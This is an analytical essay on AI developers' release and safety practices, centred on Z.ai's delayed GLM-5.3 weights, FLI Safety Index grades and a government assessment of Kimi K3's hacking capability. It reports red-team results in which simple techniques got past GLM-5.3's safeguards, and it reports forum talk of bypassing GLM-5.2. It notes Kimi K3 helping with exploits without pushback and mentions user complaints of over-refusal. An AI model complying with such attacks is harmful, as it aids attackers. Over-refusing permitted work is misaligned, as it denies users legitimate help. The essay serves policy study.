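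The teams that tested GLM-5.3 were mostly looking for flaws in other people's software, although some accounts of the launch give the impression of extensive safety testing. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, says that researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security companies put the model through "intensive red-teaming trials". *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (Lü [吕], 2026), from the business outlet Yicai, explains that the teams had been examining real code since GLM-5.2 came out and had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects. That work shows what the models can do for defenders, but it offers little evidence of whether GLM-5.3 would refuse to help an attacker. It was also finished before the delay began.

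The evidence of a change is anecdotal. A user complained on the model's Hugging Face page that GLM-5.3 refuses more requests than GLM-5.2 did, and does so in exactly the language that Claude uses. Z.ai may have strengthened the refusal training, or the model may have picked up the habit from text that Claude wrote. In the second case, one developer's safeguards would have reached another through training data, without anyone at Z.ai deciding to adopt them. Neither explanation establishes when the change happened, and GLM-5.3 may have refused just as many requests at launch.

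Outside tests suggest that whatever Z.ai did was not enough. Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, depending on the test, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits when open models look dangerous, so its result needs independent support. Three other assessments support it on capability. CAISI's September assessment, which Fasano and colleagues cite, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Irregular, a security research company, found that the model could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 had more than twice the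 exploit-writing ability of GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

These tests came after the release, so they can't show whether the delay made the model safer. Finding out would require running the same attacks on the launch-day version and the published weights, and Z.ai is probably the only organisation that still has both.

### GLM-5.3-Flash and later releases

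Z.ai exempted part of the GLM-5.3 family from the delay. In the second half of August, while it was still holding back the main model, it revealed that Ox Alpha, an anonymous model already popular with developers, was GLM-5.3-Flash. It published Flash's weights the same day under the standard MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Flash has 321 billion weights, compared with the main model's 753 billion, so more people can afford to run it. According to noze, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times by 2 September, compared with 94,403 times for the main model.

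Flash may be less dangerous, as smaller models usually are, and a policy of delaying only models above some level of hacking ability would be sensible. Flash's scores on the same cybersecurity tests would show whether it is, but the model card compares GLM-5.3 with seven other models and leaves Flash out. A low score would support Z.ai's explanation for holding back the main model, while a score close to the main model's would cast doubt on it.

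Between August and early December 2026, no other Chinese developer is known to have copied the delay of GLM-5.3. Moonshot later introduced some limits, but it also published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by November. DeepSeek's commissioned evaluation came out long after the model it covered. One case is too few for a norm, although other developers may not yet have had a model that gave them the same reason to wait.

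### Why did Z.ai wait?

Z.ai may have been alarmed by its own model, GLM-5.3. It wrote in the model card that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities, so some improvement was expected, but the model's ability to exploit them more than doubled. No other Chinese model in Z.ai's table scored above 40 percent on ExploitBench. Finding flaws was no longer unusual for a Chinese model, as DeepSeek's August model came within about a point of GLM-5.3 on CyberGym. If Z.ai was worried about exploitation, that could explain why it was the only company to wait.

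The date is also consistent with a common shock, in which developers respond separately to the same rise in capability. In July the British institute, AISI, estimated that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed models in cyber capability by four to seven months. On that estimate, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, whatever Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 arrived at the start of that period.

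Z.ai was probably following Anthropic's example, at least in how it presented the release. Its precautions resemble Anthropic's. Z.ai started with a small group of partners, reserved the sensitive functions for verified users and offered help to open-source projects. It also promised to expand access "through a consistent and responsible process", which Baptista and Chen describe as echoing the language of Project Glasswing. A hazard could explain why Z.ai took precautions, but a company reacting only to its own test results could have chosen many others, such as removing some training data or quietly postponing the launch.

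Whether this was emulation or learning depends on what Z.ai thought the example had shown. Project Glasswing had given evidence that defenders can find many flaws if they get a model early. A company that had learned from this would base the length of its delay on how quickly people fix software. Z.ai's public register of vulnerabilities suggests that it did not. When noze read the register on 18 August, it listed 2,436 findings, of which Z.ai had disclosed 53, or about 2 percent. The rest were under embargo, which usually means that a fix is not ready, although some vendors may already have had one. Google's Project Zero, a team of vulnerability researchers, normally gives vendors 90 days. Z.ai's two-week head start is short by that standard, which fits the prediction that emulators copy the visible parts of a practice and neglect the method.

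Z.ai, by contrast, may have learned from its own users that there is a case for publishing weights quickly. In July, Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents after American models had refused to help. This is evidence that open models can be useful to defenders.

The timing supports reputation as a motive for the delay, because GLM-5.2 had already brought Z.ai unwelcome attention. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that people on Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easily they could get around the model's safeguards. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. On 8 July, CAISI completed an assessment which found that the safeguards allowed help with developing exploits. The next flagship came with an announcement about this problem, posted in English on X, which China blocks. A third party's copy of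 the *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program* application shows that Z.ai used a Google Form, which is also blocked in China. Lü's launch-day article for Chinese readers covers the vulnerabilities and the benchmark scores in some detail but doesn't mention the delay. This suggests that Z.ai had a foreign audience in mind.

If so, it persuaded only part of that audience. Wagner saw the delay as a sign that Chinese practices were becoming more sophisticated. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to it and warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

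Chinese regulation is a weaker explanation for the delay. If officials had ordered it, other developers should have delayed releases at about the same time, and Z.ai would have had to explain why Flash was exempt. DeepSeek had released a model the day before without announcing any safety delay. Lü describes Chinese security teams reporting their findings to two national vulnerability databases, but those reports concerned flaws in other software. It remains possible that an official spoke privately to one company, which would not have left this kind of evidence.

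Market access is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Z.ai was gaining customers among Western developers, and Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering how to regulate open models. A visible precaution could reassure both customers and regulators. But nobody has identified a customer or foreign authority that asked for one, and a buyer worried about security would presumably have wanted the test results.

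The commercial explanation is the hardest for Z.ai to dismiss, because Chinese companies were already launching hosted models before releasing the weights. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) reports that Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers before anyone could download it.

| Model | Who could use it first | Time until anyone could download it | Safety reason given for the gap |
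|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Paying subscribers | About 3 days | No |
| Kimi K3 | Users of Moonshot's service | About 10 days | No |
| GLM-5.3 | Security partners and paying subscribers | 11 to 14 days | Yes |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Users of the anonymous test version | Same day as the announcement | No gap |

GLM-5.3's delay was only one to four days longer than Kimi K3's, which had no public safety justification. But it was eight to eleven days longer than the delay before Z.ai's previous release. Interconnects estimates that Z.ai normally releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, so two weeks may have felt long inside the company.

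Waiting also gave Z.ai something to sell, because for two weeks the only ordinary way to use a model that had just beaten Mythos 5 on a famous test was to pay Z.ai. The warning was also good publicity, as OpenAI's critics had said about GPT-2. Interconnects argues that Z.ai's benchmark results directly affect its share price. But Z.ai also had reason to keep any delay short, because investors like open weights too. The South China Morning Post reported that the shares closed up 32.8 percent after the announcement of GLM-5.2's full release, which coincided with the suspension of Anthropic's best models overseas.

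I think the jump in capability probably prompted Z.ai's response, Anthropic's example shaped it, and commercial habit made it easy, but public documents don't let us separate these influences. Emulation is the best-supported explanation for the form of the response, but the other two explain its timing better.

The most useful missing fact is when Z.ai chose the two-week period. If it did so before it had the cybersecurity results, that would suggest marketing, while a launch schedule changed after the results came in would suggest real concern about the model. Subscription figures for August would show how much Z.ai earned from the delay. It is also unclear whether a partner reported a problem that Z.ai then fixed, which would be direct evidence that the delay was useful.

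### Is a short delay the same norm?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai first limited access to GPT-2, Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 respectively, but the limits ended for different reasons. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, watching how people used each version before releasing the next. Anthropic has never released a Mythos model to the public without safeguards. Z.ai announced in advance roughly when it would release the weights. It said it would publish them "once the necessary safety evaluations and release preparations are complete", so a bad result could have changed the plan, but it never said what would count as a bad result. By noze's dating, the weights came out early.

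These practices reflect at least two expectations. The first is that a developer should give defenders time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. Anthropic and Z.ai both accepted this, though Z.ai allowed much less time. The second is that a developer should not give a dangerous capability to people it has not vetted unless safeguards hold. A company could fully meet the first expectation and still violate this one. Z.ai met it on its own service, at least nominally, but stopped meeting it when it published the weights.

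Z.ai openly disputes the second expectation. It argued at launch that small security teams and open-source developers need advanced defensive tools as much as the large organisations that closed developers select. Wagner called the plan a kind of Project Glasswing "with Chinese characteristics", in which openness is an asset. This is localization in Acharya's sense, because Z.ai kept the partners, the verification and the language of responsibility, but fitted them to a business that depends on publishing weights. Like the AIIA commitments, the plan omits a promise to withhold the model if the risk stays too high.

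Interconnects doubts that such precautions matter much for open-weight models, because if Z.ai doesn't publish a dangerous capability, somebody else soon will. GPT-2's history supports this. But delay can still be worthwhile when defenders use the time, as they can with software, where a patch protects everyone who installs it. Z.ai could have tied a longer embargo to the number of fixed vulnerabilities and still kept its commitment to openness. Outsiders could easily have checked that number, because Z.ai already publishes the register.

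Z.ai has said publicly that strong cyber capability is a reason to wait. If its next flagship is better at exploiting software and Z.ai still releases the weights on launch day, critics can quote that statement, and the company will have to explain what changed.

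## Do developers copy and learn from their rivals?

AI developers do copy their rivals, and the best-documented case is the release of model weights. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and by the end of that summer two Chinese competitors and OpenAI had published weights for the kinds of models they used to keep private. There is much less evidence that a developer in one jurisdiction adopted a safety practice because it worked for a developer in a rival jurisdiction.

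### Open weights after DeepSeek R1

Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but it published the weights of its flagship GLM-4.5 six months after DeepSeek released R1. Zixuan Li, who directs product and AI strategy at Z.ai, explained the change in an October 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter about Chinese technology. Li said R1 showed that "you can be really famous for open sourcing your model" and still earn money, for instance by selling API access, according to the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *China's AI Upstarts*.

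Li's account is unusually good evidence because Li named the rival and the lesson, and a company gains little by admitting that it followed a competitor. But Li was looking back after nine months and works on Z.ai's overseas business, which has the most to gain from openness. The change was also smaller than it sounds, because Li told the newsletter AI Proem that the Tsinghua University group from which Z.ai grew was already famous for its open models. R1 led the company to give away its best model as well.

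| Developer | Before R1 | After R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Published some models, kept the flagship closed | Opened its flagship in July 2025 |
| Baidu | Defended closed models | Opened Ernie 4.5 in June 2025 |
| Alibaba | Published weights, some for research use only | Loosened its licence with Qwen3, then alternated between closed and open for its strongest models |
| ByteDance | Kept Doubao closed | Still kept Doubao closed in August 2026 |
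| OpenAI | Had published no language model's weights since GPT-2 | Published two gpt-oss models in August 2025, kept its strongest models closed |

A shortage of computing power could explain the Chinese moves without any copying. Fortune (2026) attributes Chinese openness to tighter capital, limited access to advanced chips and smaller profits available at home. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power. A company that lacks the computing power to serve millions of users loses less by letting others run its model. But the American chip controls date from October 2022, and Z.ai still had a closed flagship in 2024, so although the shortage helps to explain why openness suited these companies, the release of R1 better explains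 the timing.

The companies that resisted had more to lose. According to Li, ByteDance dominates API sales in China. Alibaba runs the country's leading cloud business. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of an internal dispute at Alibaba in January 2026, in which technical staff wanted to release weights in full and managers put more emphasis on API revenue. The company then offered its most powerful Qwen 3.6 model only through an API. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks it did so for business reasons. Qwen 3.7 was also closed, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba resumed publishing the weights of its top models and followed Moonshot in asking outside hosting companies for a share of their revenue.

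This looks more like learning than emulation. Companies in DeepSeek's position followed it furthest, and Alibaba kept adjusting its policy to suit its own business, which it would have had little reason to do if it only admired DeepSeek. Li had also thought about the costs. Customers often asked why they should pay for Z.ai's service when they could run the open version themselves, and the company responded by adding a subscription for programmers and features such as search.

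Developers can still draw the wrong lesson from a rival's spectacular success. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that users liked DeepSeek's R1 because it was free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many jobs. Publishing the weights of a worse model might have achieved much less. A company that released its model openly and gained nothing would also attract less attention, so rivals would be learning from a biased sample. Li mentioned that Z.ai had about 20,000 followers on X three months after openly releasing its flagship model, while DeepSeek had around a million.

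### Openness in the United States

Open weights spread from America to China. Meinhardt and colleagues report that many Chinese laboratories built their early models on Meta's Llama before their own models overtook it. Alibaba's Qwen became the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face in September 2025.

Chinese releases then seem to have influenced the United States. President Trump called R1 "a wake-up call", and in July 2025 the White House published an AI plan that treated open-weight models as a strategic asset. The following month, OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under the same permissive licence that Alibaba used for Qwen3. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that R1 and its Chinese successors probably played a pivotal role in making Americans more willing to accept the risks of open weights. However, they note that some of the policy changes had begun earlier, and they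 cite no OpenAI executive who gives R1 as the reason, so the evidence of copying is weaker than it is for Z.ai.

In Simmons and colleagues' terms, OpenAI's move looks more like competition than emulation. It began competing for developers who want downloadable weights but kept its best models private. By December 2025, 22 models from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the larger gpt-oss model on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. Meta made a similar choice in October 2026, when it released the weights of Muse Spark Open but kept the stronger Muse Wonder closed. American companies have localized the practice of releasing weights, adapting it so that it no longer threatens their main source of revenue.

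Before publishing a model's weights, OpenAI trained the model for misuse to test how dangerous it could become. There is little public evidence that Chinese developers have adopted this precaution, although they publish stronger open models and have more use for it.

### Documents, software and people

A developer can get most of what it needs to copy a rival's safety practice for free, including Western safety frameworks and the British institute's Inspect software. Shared software can pass on a method more exactly than a shared document because everyone who runs the test follows the same steps, whereas two companies can read the same sentence about "appropriate" testing and do very different things. AI Frontiers reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw Shanghai AI Lab's work as a sign of convergence with American and British evaluations, in both the methods used and the risks tested.

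Chinese companies' technical reports show less consistent convergence. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 has a section on safety evaluations, and DeepSeek's peer-reviewed paper on R1 includes a 12-page safety report. Yet Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that DeepSeek did not appear to have tested V3.2's safety before releasing it in December 2025. If so, DeepSeek wrote a safety report for a journal but did not make such reports a routine part of its releases. The journal's reviewers probably influenced the R1 safety report more than a rival's example did.

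People can also carry a practice between companies, provided their new employer wants it. Li, who studied AI safety at MIT before joining Z.ai, said the research was not very relevant to the job, though it gave Li a sense of what OpenAI and Anthropic were doing. Perhaps ten colleagues knew about the MIT degree. Z.ai has close academic ties, since many of the people who train its models are doctoral students, but the students who help build GLM don't necessarily work on its safety.

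The interview also contains a rare account of staff at a Chinese developer reading a rival's safety work and deciding not to act on it yet. OpenAI had just published a post about training ChatGPT to discourage emotional dependence. Li and several colleagues had read it and could discuss it. But Li said that Z.ai's models did not yet perform as well as GPT-5, so "we need to chase first", and that the next model would make similar work on the current one outdated.

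Li's argument is partly right. Developers have to repeat some safety training for each new model, and a company with few staff may reasonably wait until its models are stable. But a testing procedure, or a rule about who can stop a release, carries over from one model to the next. It also takes time to set up, which is a reason to start before the model catches up. Li's argument does predict what happened ten months later, when Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 as its hacking scores approached those of Anthropic's best model. If other Chinese developers think the same way, they will adopt Western precautions when their models become comparable, however long those precautions have been available.

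### The expert brokers

Several organisations try to carry safety ideas between Chinese and Western experts. Political scientists would call them brokers, because they connect groups that have little direct contact.

Concordia AI works most closely with developers. It organises conferences, publishes reports in English about Chinese AI safety and runs its own tests. It also helped Shanghai AI Lab write its risk framework. Its forum in Shanghai in July 2026 brought together Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab.

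At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), senior Chinese and Western scientists agree on public statements of principle about dangers such as AI systems that escape human control. One of the main conveners is Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Yao and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises China's State Council, also joined Bengio and others in warning, in a 2024 *Science* article, that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI.

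The *International AI Safety Report* gives both sides a common summary of the research. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that Chinese scientists advised on the first edition and that Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write it. Ng is also named in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), as is Scott Singer, so one of the main scholars of this network also belongs to it. Researchers at Fudan University discussed the 2026 edition for Chinese readers within weeks of its release. This shows that the report reached Chinese academics, but not that any company changed a test because of it.

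The history of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which mainly represents China abroad, shows how an institution can spread by example. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, with Chinese officials and scientists present. The following June, Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference welcomed the idea of a Chinese equivalent. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed for the role, and in February 2025 the government backed CnAISDA, a network that included most of the contenders. The association's Chinese name puts "development" before "safety".

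CnAISDA copied the institutes' title and diplomatic role more than their work. The British institute started with an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 staff, and it tests models itself. AI Frontiers reported that in October 2025 CnAISDA had no staff or budget of its own and no website in Chinese. Its members test models, but they already did so before the association existed.

These brokers have clearly influenced Chinese institutions, but there is less evidence that they influenced companies. The best example is the evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI, though it came too late to affect the release. The AIIA commitments are a weaker example. Singer and colleagues treat them as a case of international ideas taking root in China, but the commitments appeared two months before CnAISDA did, so any credit belongs to members such as CAICT. No company document is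 known to be based on an IDAIS statement.

Z.ai is a useful test because it has unusually close ties to these experts. It began at Tsinghua, where CnAISDA has its address and where Yao and Xue work. If personal access were enough, Z.ai should have been the first Chinese company to publish a detailed safety framework. It signed the Seoul commitments earlier than any Chinese rival, which may reflect those ties, but it then kept its safety plan private. Access may help an idea reach a company without giving managers a reason to accept the drawbacks of publishing.

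The brokers may gain more influence by writing standards. Concordia AI reported that Zhou now chairs a new working group, apparently part of the standards committee TC260, and that Wei Kai of CAICT is one of its vice-chairs. Both are also leaders of CnAISDA. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring how countries could recognise one another's test results.

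### The arms-control precedent

Experts spread safety ideas between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose rivalry was more dangerous than the one between AI developers. Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) traces how American ideas about nuclear arms control reached the Soviet Union and became part of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles.

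In the late 1950s a loose group of American scientists and strategists argued that missile defences could make war more likely. A country that expected its defences to stop a weakened counterattack might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. Adler calls the group an epistemic community, meaning a network of experts with shared beliefs about causes and a recognised claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members disagreed about a good deal but agreed on enough to persuade the American government, which took their ideas into negotiations. The ideas also reached Soviet scientists through private meetings such as the Pugwash conferences.

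Soviet Premier Aleksei Kosygin rejected the American case against missile defence when he met President Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, in 1967. Five years later the two governments signed the treaty. This order of events supports Adler, because the theory existed in American writing long before it appeared in an agreement. But Soviet leaders may also have worried about the cost of their own system, or feared that the Americans would build a better one. They could have accepted the limit for those reasons without accepting the theory behind it.

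Adler's most relevant point for AI is that leaders had to rely on theories and models because nobody had experienced a nuclear war between two nuclear powers. This gave unusual influence to the people who developed them. Developers who worry about losing control of an AI system are in a similar position, as are the scientists at IDAIS. Singer and colleagues find that some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s, before the international summits gave them a platform, so Chinese experts did not simply receive these concerns from others.

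The comparison with the missile defence treaty works better for governments than for companies. Once Moscow and Washington were persuaded, each could control its own missile defences. Persuading Chinese officials does not by itself persuade Moonshot, and even a convinced safety researcher at Moonshot may not decide when the company publishes weights. Under the treaty, each side also accepted limits in return for the other side doing the same, and satellites helped both check compliance. A Chinese developer that adopts a strict release threshold gets no promise of similar restraint from OpenAI or Alibaba, and satellites can't observe its tests.

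The brokers also have less time and face less favorable politics than the arms-control experts did. The arms-control experts had more than a decade to make their case, while Z.ai often releases a model within hours of finishing its training, according to The Cognitive Revolution. In the 1960s the American government promoted the ideas its experts had developed, but in 2025 the new administration rescinded the previous president's AI order within hours of taking office, then put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, on a trade blacklist. Chinese experts who recommend American safety practices have to explain why the American government seems less interested in those practices.

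Companies do have one advantage over Adler's governments. They don't need a treaty, so a single developer can download a test, run it and act on the result without anyone else's agreement.

### Evidence from accidents that didn't happen

A developer deciding whether to copy a safety practice has some evidence about how well particular safeguards work. Concordia AI measured how much guardrails improved DeepSeek's model, and Project Glasswing showed how many flaws defenders could find with early access. These results don't show whether a safety framework, a dangerous-capability evaluation or a delayed release has prevented a disaster.

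Suppose a precaution halves a developer's yearly chance of causing a serious accident, from 2 percent to 1 percent. If ten developers adopt it and ten don't, there is a 74 percent chance that none of the twenty has an accident in the first year. Observers would then see no difference between the groups. By the usual statistical standards, detecting the effect would take about 230 years of data from each developer. These numbers are invented, but the effect of any precaution against a rare event is similarly hard to detect.

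Openness gave developers much faster feedback. Within days of R1's release, anyone could see its downloads climb and American technology shares fall. A company that delays a model out of caution can just as easily estimate how many customers it lost. So a developer that learns only from observed results will tend to copy rivals' commercial successes and neglect their precautions, even if the precautions are worth more.

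Emulation can still spread a safety practice without proof that it works. But developers who copy a practice this way can't tell which parts matter, so they may copy only the easiest ones, as Z.ai perhaps did with its two-week delay.

Companies can learn from each other's near misses without waiting for a disaster. Airlines report events that almost became accidents, which gives other airlines many more cases to study. AI developers could likewise report safeguards that failed in testing or models that got out of a test environment. But a company that publishes its failures helps its rivals and embarrasses itself, so it has a reason to publish fewer than its rivals need.

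Several Chinese experts have told Webster that China can rely on following the United States. If the best Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones, American developers should encounter any extraordinary danger first, and China can respond before its own models reach that point. Webster offers this as a possible reason officials have allowed open releases to continue. Developers could reason the same way.

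Watching the leading developer is a sensible way to learn about dangers that appear inside a laboratory or a hosted service, if the leader recognises the problem quickly and tells others. It works badly for the dangers of publishing weights. American companies keep their strongest models closed, so they won't be the first to find out what happens when anyone can download a model of that strength and remove its safeguards. Chinese developers are ahead in publishing weights, so they have no rival to learn from about these dangers.

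## Does public criticism change what developers do?

Public criticism sometimes gets AI developers to disclose more about safety, but there is little evidence that it changes when or how they release a model. The clearest effect came from the scientists who reviewed DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model in 2025. Low grades from an American nonprofit and a critical report from two governments either had weaker effects or had effects that a new law or a rival's example could also explain.

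If developers care about their reputation, we would expect them to improve a practice after critics complain about it, and to respond most to critics whose audience they need.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index, the best-known set of grades for AI companies. For the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey they sent to each company.

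Five of the reviewers are professors: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng. Zeng, who works in Beijing, is the only one based in China. The other two are Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth campaign group Encode.

The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). Existential safety covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Reviewers gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

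| Company | Home | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Britain, American-owned | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | United States | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba | China | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
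| xAI | United States | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | China | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | France | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

The five American or American-owned companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74, a gap of 1.04. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is almost twice as large, at 2.01. The United States, China and Europe each have one company with a failing grade, and a company from the European Union, which has the strictest AI law of the three, scored lowest. Still, four of the five American companies scored higher than every Chinese one, so a company's nationality does help predict its score.

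It predicts much less about how the models behave. Z.ai and Alibaba both earned a C- in current harms, which relies heavily on benchmark results, ahead of Meta (D-) and xAI (F). All three Chinese companies failed in risk assessment, which covers the tests a company runs and reports, and Meta got a D+.

### Did low grades lead to change?

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, only Meta improved its letter grade. Three kept the same grade and four received a lower one, including three that already had a D. If bad grades shamed companies into improving, the companies near the bottom should have improved most, because they had the most room to do so.

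Some of these changes are too small to mean much. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points. Meta gained between 0.02 and 0.32 points, given the range of scores that earn a D. The declines were larger at xAI (at least 0.35 points) and DeepSeek (at least 0.53 points).

Meta's improvement is the best evidence in the index that public criticism changes what developers do. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with a more detailed safety framework and with paying outsiders who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. But the institute also notes that Meta and four other Western companies updated their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Meta would therefore have had to do some of this work regardless of its grade.

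xAI went the other way. It had a D in the winter edition, and in 2026 it failed to answer the survey for the first time since the index began. A company that dislikes its grade can improve, but it can also stop cooperating. Answering the survey is itself one of the ten information-sharing indicators. If reviewers weighted those ten equally, ignoring the survey would cost a company at most 0.07 points directly, so xAI's drop must have other causes too. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

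Z.ai is the only Chinese company that answered the 2026 survey, and it had also answered in 2025, which suggests that it wants foreign safety experts to see it as cooperative. But it has not made the change the institute most wanted, which was to publish its safety plan. It had already told the institute that it kept the plan private, and the 2026 edition states that Z.ai still has "no published framework".

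The grades give Z.ai little reason to publish a safety framework. If it published one that earned the same C- as Meta's, its overall score would rise by about 0.17, probably enough for a D, but critics could then quote the framework against it. The institute also gave Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek the same three recommendations, word for word: publish a framework, do more safety research than the government asks for, and set up a policy for whistleblowers.

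DeepSeek's grade went from F to D and back to F within a year, which is hard to explain by changes at the company alone. Its most promising response came later, in November 2026, when Concordia AI published a critical evaluation that DeepSeek had commissioned. This was four months after DeepSeek failed the risk assessment domain, and independent review of safety tests is one of the index's indicators, so the reviewers wanted this kind of response. But DeepSeek has not said that the index influenced it, and Chinese companies outside the index were also doing more about safety. In October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported on a new safety department at ByteDance, which the index does not grade.

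### Objections to the index

The sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on AI policy. It organised the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months, and an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. One of the 37 indicators records whether a company has endorsed that statement, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the sponsor about policy.

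Independent reviewers reduce this problem, but several of them publicly advocate stricter rules. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether these advocates graded more harshly than the others, or whether Zeng graded the Chinese companies differently from the six reviewers based in the West.

Another objection is that the index mostly measures disclosure. Five of the six domains depend largely on what companies publish or tell the institute, which concedes that it has trouble distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice. A company that tests carefully and publishes nothing would get much the same grade as one that doesn't test. The index is therefore a weak guide to which model is most dangerous, but a better one to how far disclosure norms have spread.

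Developers of open-weight models, including Mistral and most Chinese developers, face a further disadvantage. One indicator measures whether a company prevents customers from retraining a model in ways that disable its safeguards. Preventing this is close to impossible once anyone can download the weights. The penalty may be fair, since the risk is real, but these developers get no credit for the benefits of openness.

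Comparisons between editions are also imperfect. The institute kept 35 indicators from the winter edition and added two to the current harms domain, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use. Trager also joined the panel. A company's grade could fall because reviewers asked a new question, even if the company had not changed. The institute could fix this by also publishing each company's score on the 35 old indicators.

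It has tried to be fair to Chinese companies by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese AI rules, so that they don't judge those companies only by Western habits of voluntary disclosure. The summary can raise or lower grades. A reviewer may credit a company for obeying a strict rule, or may conclude that the rating reflects the rules more than the company's own efforts, as the 2026 edition does for all three Chinese companies.

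### The Kimi K3 assessment

Criticism is most likely to change a release if it arrives before the developer publishes the weights. That happened with Moonshot's Kimi K3, which went online as a hosted service on 16 July 2026, with the weights due by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American government testing institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

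The institutes ran two main tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets in turning each flaw into an attack. The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

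Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code it chose on the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models.

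Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while two closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, so the result shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack but not how reliably. The network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no defenders, there was no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a path to the end. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone gave it initial access.

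The criticism of Moonshot concerned its safeguards, which did not stop the model from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations when testers told it to. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the model as helping "without pushback".

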